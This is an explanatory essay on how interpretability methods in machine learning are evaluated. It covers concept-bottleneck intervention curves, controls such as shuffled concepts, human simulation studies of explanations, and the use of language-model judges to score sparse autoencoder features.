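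Any score that subtracts starting accuracy favors models that start out worse. Model A's larger gain is partly due to its starting ten points lower. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in an artificial task where models sort pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. A concept bottleneck model with the right list of concepts went from 84.5% to 92.0% when the program corrected everything, a gain of 7.5 points. Another model, whose list left out some types of foot, went from 77.6% to 85.7%, a larger gain of 8.1 points. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore also subtract the accuracy of an ordinary network, which was 88% on this task. By that measure, the first model was 4 points ahead of the network and the second was about 2 points behind, which is a much better guide for deciding whether to use a concept bottleneck at all.

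The same problem affects scores that count harm. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a program corrected 50 bird concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the largest rise in loss at any point along the way. Endpoint accuracy would miss such a rise if the model recovered by the end. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, warn that a low harm score can mislead as well. They split the effect of the corrections in two:

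loss after = loss before + harm − useful gain

Harm averages the increases in loss, and useful gain averages the decreases. In a test on birds, a training method that penalises harmful corrections reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts, but it also led to a higher loss after correction for every set. Nearly all of that increase was present before the program corrected anything, so it came mostly from worse initial predictions.

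Lai and colleagues used breast ultrasound to compare a method that trains for the average correction with one that trains for the worst. They gave both models the same starting predictions so that a bad start could not affect the comparison. Training for the worst case reduced harm in all 21 comparisons but lost more useful gain each time. A model can cause less harm by responding less to every correction, including the helpful ones. Lai and colleagues therefore recommend reporting harm and useful gain together with the loss before and after correction. Most papers that report only a gain would be better if they did the same.

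### The order of the corrections

Shin and colleagues showed that the number of corrections needed to reduce a model's error depends on which concepts the program corrects first. With the same kind of model and the same data, the program needed 43 corrections to halve the error when it corrected bird concepts in random order, but only 12 when it began with the concepts the model predicted with the least certainty.

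To find the uncertain concepts, Shin and colleagues gave each one the score

sⱼ = 1 / |ĉⱼ − 0.5|

where ĉⱼ is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A concept at 0.5 is a coin toss, so it comes first. One at 0.99 is probably right already, and checking it would usually waste a correction. Random order wastes many corrections in this way, especially with 112 concepts, most of which the model predicts accurately.

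They also tried other orders, and none was best everywhere. One began with the concepts whose correction was expected to change the label probabilities most. It worked best on the skin images, though its advantage over random order was smaller than the advantages seen on birds. Another began with the concepts whose predictions were furthest from the truth. It did extremely well but can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing the truth in advance. On artificial data, an order that did worse than random when every class was distinct became the best practical choice when classes came in groups of ten with similar concepts.

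The unit of correction also matters. When Shin and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in 28 groups, halving the error took 11 groups in random order and 7 when the most uncertain groups came first. The advantage of a good order fell from more than threefold to about one and a half times. A method can therefore look more or less efficient depending on whether a "correction" means one yes-or-no entry or a whole group, and curves from papers that count differently are not comparable.

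Correcting one concept can also change others, though in most concept bottleneck models it leaves them as they were. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, points out that birds with black crowns usually have black throats and black underparts too, so a correction to the crown should affect the other two. Park's model learns typical combinations of concepts. When the program corrects one concept, the model gives more weight to the combinations that fit the correction and updates the remaining concepts. Park reports more effective corrections than with earlier methods on all four datasets tested. This would be useful to someone with little time, but the improvement comes from learning which concepts tend to occur together, so it doesn't show that anyone finds the model easier to understand.

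In some cases, the order of corrections determines whether they help at all. *TRACE* (2026) presents a model that uses brain scans to judge how a tumour is responding to treatment, and scores the model by its average performance over one to eight corrections. When concepts were corrected in a ranked order, performance rose sharply over roughly the first five corrections. In random order, it fell below the uncorrected level after more than two corrections. The paper attributes this drop to some concepts depending on others. For example, correcting a tumour's measured size but not the percentage change calculated from it leaves the model with contradictory figures.

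A recovery score therefore depends on both the model and the correction order. Laguna and colleagues represent the order in their formula with π. Researchers comparing models should fix the order in advance and also report results for a random order. If an order requires the true label or the true concepts, its curve shows what recovery is possible in principle rather than what a user could achieve.

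### Why researchers favour the test

Recovery is a causal test because the program changes a concept inside the model and keeps the rest of the list as it was, so any change in the label must come from that concept. A correlation between a probe and the output can't establish this. The test shows causes only within the model, as Koh and colleagues stress. In their example, swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling entry can improve the prediction, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

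The curve also gives limited evidence about cause. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* distinguishes corrections that insert the true value from experiments that set a concept to the same fixed value for every input. Fixing the value can help estimate the concept's average effect on the label. The gain from correcting it depends on both that effect and how often the model gets the concept wrong. Every prediction could depend heavily on a concept, yet correcting it would add nothing to the curve if the model already predicted it correctly every time.

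The same paper offers a theoretical reason to care about recovery. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if both reach the same result from the same inputs after the model's terms are translated into the user's. A person given a complete and correct list of a bird's concepts could often name the species. If the model can't do so from the same list, it is reasoning differently from the person. The correction test checks part of this, but it compares the model's answers with the dataset's labels rather than with what the user would have concluded.

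The test also needs no human participants. No group of radiologists would work through 512 orderings of 50 concepts, but once a dataset has concept labels, a computer can run thousands of corrections, and other teams can repeat the experiment exactly. Few datasets have these labels, however. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird dataset.

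Finally, supporters can argue that the test resembles something people might do in practice. A radiologist could plausibly tell a program that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, whereas clinicians have no reason to delete pixels from a photograph. Koh and colleagues note that most of the concept values behind their x-ray corrections came from a single radiologist. They suggest, based on this, that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that confirming this would require careful studies with people.

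This argument is strongest in medicine and much weaker for birds. Skirzyński and colleagues list the bird dataset among those where correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. They also measured how much depends on having a perfect corrector. In the robot task, they simulated an expert who gets each concept right 80% of the time. Correcting at most one uncertain concept raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, but correcting all of them left it at 86.0%. With perfect corrections, accuracy reached about 92% and stayed there. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time left accuracy slightly below where it started, mainly because its mistakes fell on the concept that most often needed correcting. An ordinary intervention curve thus describes a corrector who never errs, and it can keep rising where a fallible one would do harm. (Experiments with real users are a separate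 body of evidence.)

The usual curve also leaves out the time people spend checking concepts. For routine work that a model does alone unless it is unsure, Skirzyński and colleagues calculate the work saved as the share of cases the model handles minus the share of concepts people have to check. They applied this measure to checking completed Sudoku boards. Verifying every concept on the doubtful boards let a standard concept bottleneck model handle 88.5% of cases instead of 79.8%, but the work saved fell from 79.8% to 74.5% on average, with wide variation between runs.

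### From the curve to interpretability

Galliamov and colleagues infer interpretability from recovery after corrections. During training, they add a penalty that limits how much the concepts can record about the image, intended to keep out details unrelated to the concepts' names. They then correct groups of concepts in random order, repeat this five times and average the results. With the penalty, accuracy rose with each additional group corrected. They conclude that the models "truly leverage accurate concept information" and have little leakage, meaning information in the concept scores beyond what the named concepts express. In the joint models trained without the penalty, accuracy dipped partway through the corrections, which they attribute to leakage.

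Part of this inference is sound. If f didn't depend on the concepts, correcting them would have no effect, so a rise in accuracy shows that f uses at least some of them, and in a helpful direction. Galliamov and colleagues also report improvements in separate leakage scores, so their case doesn't rest on the curve alone. But a smooth average curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging over several random orders can hide dips that occur at different points in each one. *Harmful Partial Interventions* follows each order separately for this reason.

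Galliamov and colleagues also checked their scores by replacing some of the bird concepts with random values and retesting the models. They expected the scores to fall, and average accuracy mostly did. It fell from 54.4 with intact concepts to 32.1 with 64 random ones for a standard joint model, and from 65.6 to 30.5 for the same model with one version of the penalty. But the average gain, which is meant to indicate good concepts, was higher with 64 random concepts, the most they tested, than with none for both versions of the penalty. In one version it rose from 0.069 to 0.099. This may be because a lower starting accuracy leaves more room to gain.

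Other papers draw similar conclusions from less evidence. *SL-CBM* (2026) compares its own model with two rivals on the birds, entering corrections in several of the orders that Shin and colleagues studied. Corrections improved only its own model and made the others worse. The paper concludes that its model is better aligned with the concepts, and that corrections can do damage when a model has not learned them faithfully. That is reasonable, but the training method and the way corrections are entered can also turn a gain into a loss. *Caption Bottleneck Models* treats gains of 12.2 to 13.8 points from adding concepts as a test of whether its concepts act as real evidence. Each added concept came from the image's true class, so it gave the model a strong hint about the answer. The gains show that the model responds to relevant text, but not that its earlier predictions depended on the concepts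 it had chosen itself.

Laguna and colleagues' work raises a different problem for equating recovery with interpretability. They found a way to correct concepts in an ordinary network without a bottleneck. A probe predicts the concepts from the network's internal values, and a program searches for a small change to those values that makes the probe's output match the corrected concepts. The network then computes its output from the changed values. They also trained networks to respond well to these corrections, using their recovery measure as the target. On chest x-rays, ordinary networks didn't respond usefully to corrections before this training, but afterward they did, and they outperformed concept bottleneck models.

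These networks recover better after corrections, but most of their computation still has no names that a person could read, so recovery is not the same thing as interpretability. Laguna and colleagues claim only that the networks are more "intervenable", which is more careful than calling them more interpretable. Their result also means that researchers can train directly for a high recovery score. Once they do, the score still fairly measures how well corrections work, but it is much weaker evidence of anything else.

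### Shuffling the concepts

Accuracy might rise after a correction only because any change of the same size would have helped, whichever concepts it was applied to. Shi and colleagues tested this possibility with a shuffled-concept control.

Their model compares the concepts it finds in an image with those it associates with the name of each class. For each test image, the program took the concepts labelled as present and raised their scores by a fixed amount:

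new score = old score + s × δ, for each concept labelled as present

Here δ is the 90th percentile of the positive concept scores, and s sets the strength of the edit. Shi and colleagues chose s = 0.5 because stronger edits made more of the originally correct answers wrong. The program never lowered the score of a concept that the model had wrongly detected.

The control used shuffled labels, so each push went to the wrong concepts. Shuffling removed only the match between a concept's name and its place in the model. Every image still had the same number of concepts raised, and the overall pattern of common and rare concepts didn't change.

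| Accuracy | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.74% | 76.46% |
| Correct concepts raised | 87.06% | 83.16% |
| Shuffled concepts raised | 81.08% | 53.54% |

Raising the right concepts increased accuracy by 5.3 points on ImageNet and 6.7 on the birds, while raising shuffled ones lowered it slightly on ImageNet and by 23 points on the birds. The improvement therefore depends on which concepts the program raises, not just how many. Adding the shuffled comparison takes almost no extra work and improves on an intervention curve alone. On the birds, the benefit of correction is still the 6.7 points gained over no correction. The 30-point gap between the right and shuffled concepts overstates it, because shuffled labels give the model false information and make it less accurate.

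The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the labels worked partly as a hint about the class. To label the training images, Shi and colleagues asked the object-detection program only about concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, every concept the program reported was already associated with the right answer. Shuffling the labels removes this hint along with their meaning, so the control can't separate the two effects. Giving each image the labels of a different image from the same class would help, because it would keep the hint while making some of the labels wrong for the picture. If accuracy rose just as much, the improvement would depend little on whether the labels matched the picture.

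## The case for testing people

Researchers can compute a deletion score or an intervention curve without anyone reading an explanation, so many researchers think that only testing people on a task can show whether they understand the model. They also doubt the common assumption that more correct explanations produce better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that nobody had tested this assumption with controlled levels of correctness before their experiment with 200 people.

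### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some describe it in terms of mental states that are hard to observe in an experiment. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) leaves that dispute open and offers a working account. On this account, people who understand some aspect of an AI system typically have certain abilities, and the stronger these abilities are, the better they understand it.

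The paper sorts the abilities into six groups. Its main example is a program that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April. Two of the tests in the table use a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of simple questions about the input.

| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | A manager sees that April ranks 10th | Most studies take it for granted |
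| Assessing | April can tell whether her rejection was unfair | People choose between equally accurate models that rely on different evidence |
| Predicting | A careers consultant foresees that April will rank highly | People work out a decision tree's output for a given input |
| Intervening | April changes her application to raise her rank | People say which values must change to alter the tree's output |
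| Explaining | A manager tells April why the program rejected her | People find the reason that a model fails |
| Designing | A developer builds a program that meets a standard of fairness | Speith and colleagues know of no experiments |

Finding a model's errors is a form of assessing it, stating its rule is a form of explaining it, and correcting it is a form of intervening. Oracle interventions on a concept bottleneck model don't test whether people can intervene, because a program selects which concept values to enter.

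The abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, but a person can have one without another. Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works. Someone might also be able to explain a decision but know too little about hiring to judge whether it was appropriate. Success on one kind of test is therefore limited evidence of the other abilities. The right test depends on why somebody needs to understand the model. April needs to assess a single decision. An auditor also has to predict whether the program will keep treating applicants fairly, and a developer who finds that it doesn't must be able to change it.

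Critics object that people can understand something without being able to show it, for instance because they lack the words. People can also recite an explanation or guess well without understanding. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting and lucky guessing don't really count as explaining and predicting. A careful researcher can check for them by asking people to reword the explanation or to predict many altered cases. Speith and colleagues also rule out asking people whether they understand. They cite psychology experiments, including one by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002 that found people consistently overestimated how well they understood everyday objects.

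Krishnan, a critic they answer at length, would drop the word "understanding" and measure directly whether a system is fair or safe. Their best reply is that the same gaps in understanding recur across many such goals, so it helps to study those gaps separately from any one goal.

They concede that on a stricter philosophical account, any test of abilities is only a fallible proxy for understanding. They are right, and the same is true of every experiment in this area. But a test of what people can do is a much closer proxy than a score that involves no people. Later work has sometimes been less careful. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) says that people understand something if and only if they have one or more of the abilities. Recognizing is one of these abilities, so a manager who could only read April's rank would count as understanding the program.

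### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to score, because the model's actual output settles whether the person was right. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts what the model will output. If uᵢ is the person's prediction for input i and ŷᵢ is the model's output, then over N inputs

accuracy = (1/N) × (number of inputs for which uᵢ = ŷᵢ)

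The person has to give the same answer as the model, even when the model is wrong. If the bird model classifies a sparrow as a finch, the person's correct answer is "finch."

A high accuracy doesn't show that the explanations helped, since people may predict well without them. Researchers therefore calculate a gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose two groups of people study a model that approves or refuses loans. Both see examples of its decisions and then predict its output for new applications. They go through the examples again, with explanations added for only one group, and predict a second time.

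| Group | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | 62% | 74% | 12 points |
| No explanations | 62% | 69% | 7 points |

People who never saw an explanation improved by 7 points through practice alone, so the explanations added 74 − 69 = 5 points. Without this second group, the explanations would seem to have added 12 points. If the groups had started at different levels, the researcher could compare how much each group changed instead.

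In counterfactual simulation, people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. A person might see that the model refused a loan to someone with a low income and large debts, read an explanation of the refusal, and say whether the model would still refuse if the debts were half as large. This comes closer to what April needs to know when she revises her application. Doshi-Velez and Kim first suggested asking people to edit the input themselves until the output changed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had a program make the edits and asked people to predict the result, which is easier to do on a large scale. Researchers have since used the test on language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites one such study, in which explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on tasks that require knowledge.

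### When the explanation contains the answer

In the simplest version of forward simulation, the person sees an input and its explanation, then predicts the output. Many explanations make this trivial. LIME, a popular method that weights each feature by its influence on one output, also reports a predicted probability for each label. Someone who reads "92% positive" next to a film review can predict the output without learning anything about how the model works.

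Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for both explanation and prediction. The practice continued after their paper. In *InterroLang* (2023), participants read explanations of a model's prediction for an input and then guessed that same prediction. The six participants were two students and four of the paper's authors.

One remedy is to explain some inputs and test people on others, so that they have to apply what they learned. In a counterfactual test, the researcher can explain the original input and ask about the altered one.

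People can also predict a model well by doing its job themselves. Hase and Bansal trained a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and it was right 81% of the time. A reader who labelled every review correctly would match it 81% of the time while knowing nothing about it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which would leave such a reader at 50%. They also balanced the altered inputs, so that the model's output changed for half of them. But participants then see far more of the model's errors than they would in ordinary use, so their scores don't measure how often they would predict it correctly there.

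Hase and Bansal also made people answer every question. If people could skip questions, an explanation that covers only a few cases very well could still get a high score.

People can also score well on a test by matching new inputs to similar ones they remember. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of prediction tests for explanations of language models, draws its test questions from a different distribution than the examples. This makes memory less useful, so a good score is more likely to reflect knowledge of how the model reasons.

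### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal used two datasets: short excerpts from film reviews, and records of people's circumstances from which a model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation. LIME lists weighted features, and Anchor gives a rule under which the model is very likely to produce the same output. The prototype method shows the most similar case the model has learned, and the decision boundary method shows a series of small edits that would flip the output. The composite method combines the other four.

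The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 sessions and 2,166 responses. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's output and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. The counterfactual test also had two rounds, and participants saw explanations of the original inputs only in the second.

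The table gives average accuracy before explanations and the change in percentage points after each kind of explanation. The first two columns of figures split the responses by dataset, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
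| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the income model's output, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Combining all the explanations didn't clearly help.

Even the two positive results are weaker than they look. The table holds 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will seem significant by chance. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for this. But the margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points, as in the loan example. It is good evidence against large gains from most of these methods, but it can't rule out moderate ones.

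The study also had no control group that repeated the test without explanations, which would have shown how much participants improved through practice alone. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations "by design", but participants had also seen the examples and the questions before. Practice probably didn't add much, since four of the five methods produced almost no improvement or a slight decline in the forward test.

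One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate but not very helpful. The model labelled a review that began "A bittersweet film, simple in form" as positive. A program changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the label became negative. The Anchor explanation of the original label was the single word "bittersweet". That rule applies only to reviews that contain the word, so people couldn't use it to predict the label once the word was gone. After people saw explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 predictions for this example were right.

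Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would get the counterfactual questions right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The composite received some of the highest ratings despite its unimpressive results, which supports Speith and colleagues' decision to exclude self-reported understanding.

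### Model size as an older proxy

Long before most of these experiments, researchers judged how hard a model was to understand by its size. They counted the rules in a list, the questions in a decision tree or the terms in a formula, and treated a smaller number as better. This seems reasonable, since nobody would expect to follow a tree with 5,000 questions as easily as one with five. Studies of people have had mixed results. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite an experiment on house prices in which longer explanations made a model harder to simulate, but also two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

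Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of complexity matter. They wrote lists of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. The fictional setting kept participants from relying on what they already knew about food or illness. Participants used the rules, which stayed on the screen throughout, to choose a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the recommendation.

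In separate experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts, and how often the same conditions reappeared. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the list could either define once under a name or write out wherever it was needed. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and didn't take a long break partway through. The table shows how each change affected how long people took to answer correctly.

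| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Conditions repeated once more | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts slowed people down far more than extra lines did, and repeated conditions had no clear effect. Judging by the p-values, the effect of length seems reliable only for medicines, although it is described in the paper's text as reliable only for meals.

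Lage and colleagues expected people to work faster when the list named and defined its concepts, but people were slower. Naming a concept makes each rule shorter but adds a line to define it. A metric that rewards short rules would therefore give the slower version a better score, while one that rewards fewer lines would give it a worse score. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses "size" as a proxy without testing their particular measure of it on people.

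The experiment also supports a narrower claim than researchers usually make for small models. Complexity made the rules more work to use, but there is no evidence that it stopped people from understanding them. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first, so people spent longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. The filter may have contributed to this result, because it removed most of those who found the task difficult. Participants also found the slower lists harder to use, though people paid per task have a reason to prefer quick ones.

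### The 2026 call for better foundations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) restated the case for testing people in *Position*, a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They argue that researchers have produced explanation methods faster than they have worked out what the methods are for. They want fewer improvised methods and more work on definitions, evaluation and practical use. They say tests with people should measure whether explanations improve performance on a specific task, not whether users find them plausible or satisfying.

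To find out what researchers do now, they had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test correctness, but only 11% included a user study. That 11% is far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found for the whole literature, but about half the share, one in five, that Nauta and colleagues had found earlier. The figures are rough, because the team agreed with 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand, and that error rate could considerably distort a figure as low as 11%.

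They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty-six said the methods had helped at least moderately, but only four had run a user study, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, and most respondents probably couldn't have known whether the explanations were any good.

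The paper makes an exception for research on a model's internal workings that mainly aims "to advance scientific understanding". This seems right, because a discovery about how a network does arithmetic can be true and important even if it never helps a user. But the boundary is hard to draw. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do, and they ask whether it makes models safer. Researchers who claim those benefits are claiming that the knowledge helps somebody do something better, so the exception shouldn't excuse them from testing whether it does.

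Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning's increasingly accurate predictions were a clear sign of progress, and that explainability has no such sign. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes the field will agree on a shared challenge like ImageNet, where better results would count as progress in understanding models. A prediction test with people is an obvious candidate, though it would cover only one of the six abilities.

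### Problems with the tests themselves

Experiments on people can be as badly designed as any other metric. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, another ICML paper, reviewed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. They report that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that most bear little resemblance to real users and real applications. (The size of the review also confirms that Suh and colleagues' count was much too low.)

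A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the model. Including one in a test shows how much of an improvement comes from the content of an explanation and how much from simply having one. In the loan example, suppose a third group saw explanations made of randomly chosen features and reached 73% in the second round. Only 1 point of the 5-point improvement would then come from the content of the real explanations. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will please users more than none, unless it is obviously false. The problem can also affect performance, since the fraud analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment did about as well with random explanations as with real ones.

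The choice of participants also limits what these studies show. Hase and Bansal tested students with a quantitative background, and 93% of Lage and colleagues' participants were from the United States or Canada. Neither group represents radiologists or loan applicants. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) criticises researchers who don't justify the number of people they test or who draw conclusions about people they didn't test. It recommends asking participants about their technical background, because this can affect the results. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that many studies don't report participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, so readers often can't judge whom the results apply to.

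Researchers also need to validate the questions they ask participants. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), very few studies check whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. This is less of a problem for prediction tests than for questionnaires, because researchers can check participants' predictions against the model's output.

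Pičulin and colleagues conclude that the field needs better user studies and should rely less on evaluation without users. Their findings support the first recommendation more directly than the second. Poor experiments on people make "tested with users" weak evidence until the reader knows what the control group saw, but they don't make automatic metrics any more valid.

Another objection is that user studies test the wrong thing. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) accepts that they can show how well an explanation is presented to its audience, but argues that the algorithm behind it needs its own, mostly automatic validation. If people learn nothing from a heatmap, it may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to read, and the low gain doesn't show which. This is a good reason to check whether explanations are correct as well as testing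 them on people.

The most common complaint about testing people is that it is slow and expensive. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), an article by researchers who ran studies on real uses of explanations, describes the work as time-consuming. The healthcare review notes that because of the expense, teams usually wait to test until they have a late prototype, which is presumably harder to change. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) says that computer science also discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, on the grounds that such papers offer nothing new.

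A small study can be fairly cheap. Hase and Bansal paid their students $15 an hour, but they had so few that the margin of error was too wide to detect moderate gains. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest paying for one experiment to check whether an automatic metric predicts how well people do a particular task. Researchers could then use the metric for that task between user studies, but not in place of them. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) instead runs synthetic user studies to narrow down the candidate explanations before real people see any. Its method correctly predicted which explanations people preferred in three tasks. This could save a good deal of money, but ratings tracked performance poorly in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so a method that predicts preferences may still pick the wrong explanation.

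## The case for a language model as the reader

Hase and Bansal needed 39 sessions with students to test five kinds of explanation. A large language model has far more internal parts than anyone could test this way. Many researchers therefore have a second language model, known as a judge, read the explanations instead. Supporters say that nothing else is practical for a whole model, and that the judge's answers are close to those people would give.

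### More parts than people can read

Most of this work describes the parts of a model rather than its individual outputs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) contrast neural networks with aeroplanes. Engineers gave an aeroplane's wings and wheels their purposes and can check each one, but training leaves no record of what each part of a network does. People can inspect a few parts by hand, but Dreyer and colleagues argue that modern models are too large for this. Their system runs without human input, even when it measures how interpretable each part is to humans.

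A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal values at one point as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text, from which it can rebuild the originals. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature and hope that it responds to one idea a person could name, such as round shapes or tourism. (These features are inside the model, unlike the input features that a feature attribution scores.)

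In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. To check their judge, they also had three people study 30 features, and each person made 450 predictions. At that rate, each person would have to make almost a million predictions to cover all 65,536 features. Language models scored a sample of 128 features in about ten minutes.

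### How a feature gets its score

In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace automated scoring to 2023 work by Bills and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL from texts that strongly activated it. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

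In many later versions, the judge only has to predict whether the feature activates in a text. Jin and colleagues first give a language model 15 short texts in which a feature activated, with the activating words marked. For one feature, these included "round" in a text about a bowl, "circular" in one about craters and "cylindrical" in one about a tube. The model summarizes the pattern in at most 30 words, in this case as words describing round or circular shapes. A second model, the judge, receives that description and 15 new texts, and lists the texts in which it predicts the feature will activate.

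Let jᵢ be 1 if the judge expects activation in text i and 0 if it doesn't, and let aᵢ record in the same way what the feature actually did. Over N texts,

score = (1/N) × (number of texts for which jᵢ = aᵢ)

Here is an invented example with ten texts and the description "words for round shapes".

| Text | Judge expects activation | Feature activates | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "a round wooden table" | yes | yes | yes |
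| 2. "the circular face of the clock" | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. "the final round of the contest" | no | yes | no |
| 4. "a ring of standing stones" | yes | no | no |
| 5–10. Six texts on other subjects | no | no | yes, all six |

The judge is right about eight of the ten texts, so the score is 0.8, only 0.1 higher than a judge that never expected activation would have scored. The two mistakes suggest that the feature responds to particular words, such as "round", whatever they mean in the sentence. Someone who read only the description and the score would miss this.

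The procedure resembles forward simulation, but the judge predicts whether one internal part of the model will respond, not what the model will output. A person could know what activates a feature without knowing how it affects the output. Feldhus and Kopf point out that the judge is itself a model that nobody fully understands, so a high score may come from its skill at matching patterns rather than from a good description.

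### What researchers asked people to do

Before relying on a judge, researchers usually compare it with a few people. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and recruited three annotators at a university. The annotators read the examples for a feature, wrote their own description and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it.

Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. This is strong agreement, although most of the texts were unrelated to the feature and easy to reject. In the printed example about round shapes, roughly a third of the texts fit the description. Two readers who each picked a third at random would agree only about 56% of the time.

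The scores based on the annotators' predictions and those based on GPT-5-mini's were less closely related. The correlation averaged r = 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. One likely reason is that scores averaged around 0.9, so features were probably bunched near the top of the scale, where one or two different answers can change their order. GPT-5-mini is therefore better at answering as people do than at ranking features as people would. Replacing it with the larger GPT-5 hardly changed the averages.

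This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace people at this task, but much weaker evidence that the descriptions help anyone, because the annotators worked from descriptions they had written themselves and never had to use the model's. They also weren't asked to predict what Gemma would write next or explain why.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that describes what activates a feature, what the model becomes more likely to write when a researcher amplifies the feature, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism, and amplifying it makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. A language-model judge scores the proposed connection from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more passes.

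Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders then rated how plausible the connection was in 40 of these interpretations, also from 1 to 5, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with their ratings, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched theirs in 38 and 37 of the 40 cases. The rank correlation between the two researchers' own ratings was only slightly higher, at 0.865.

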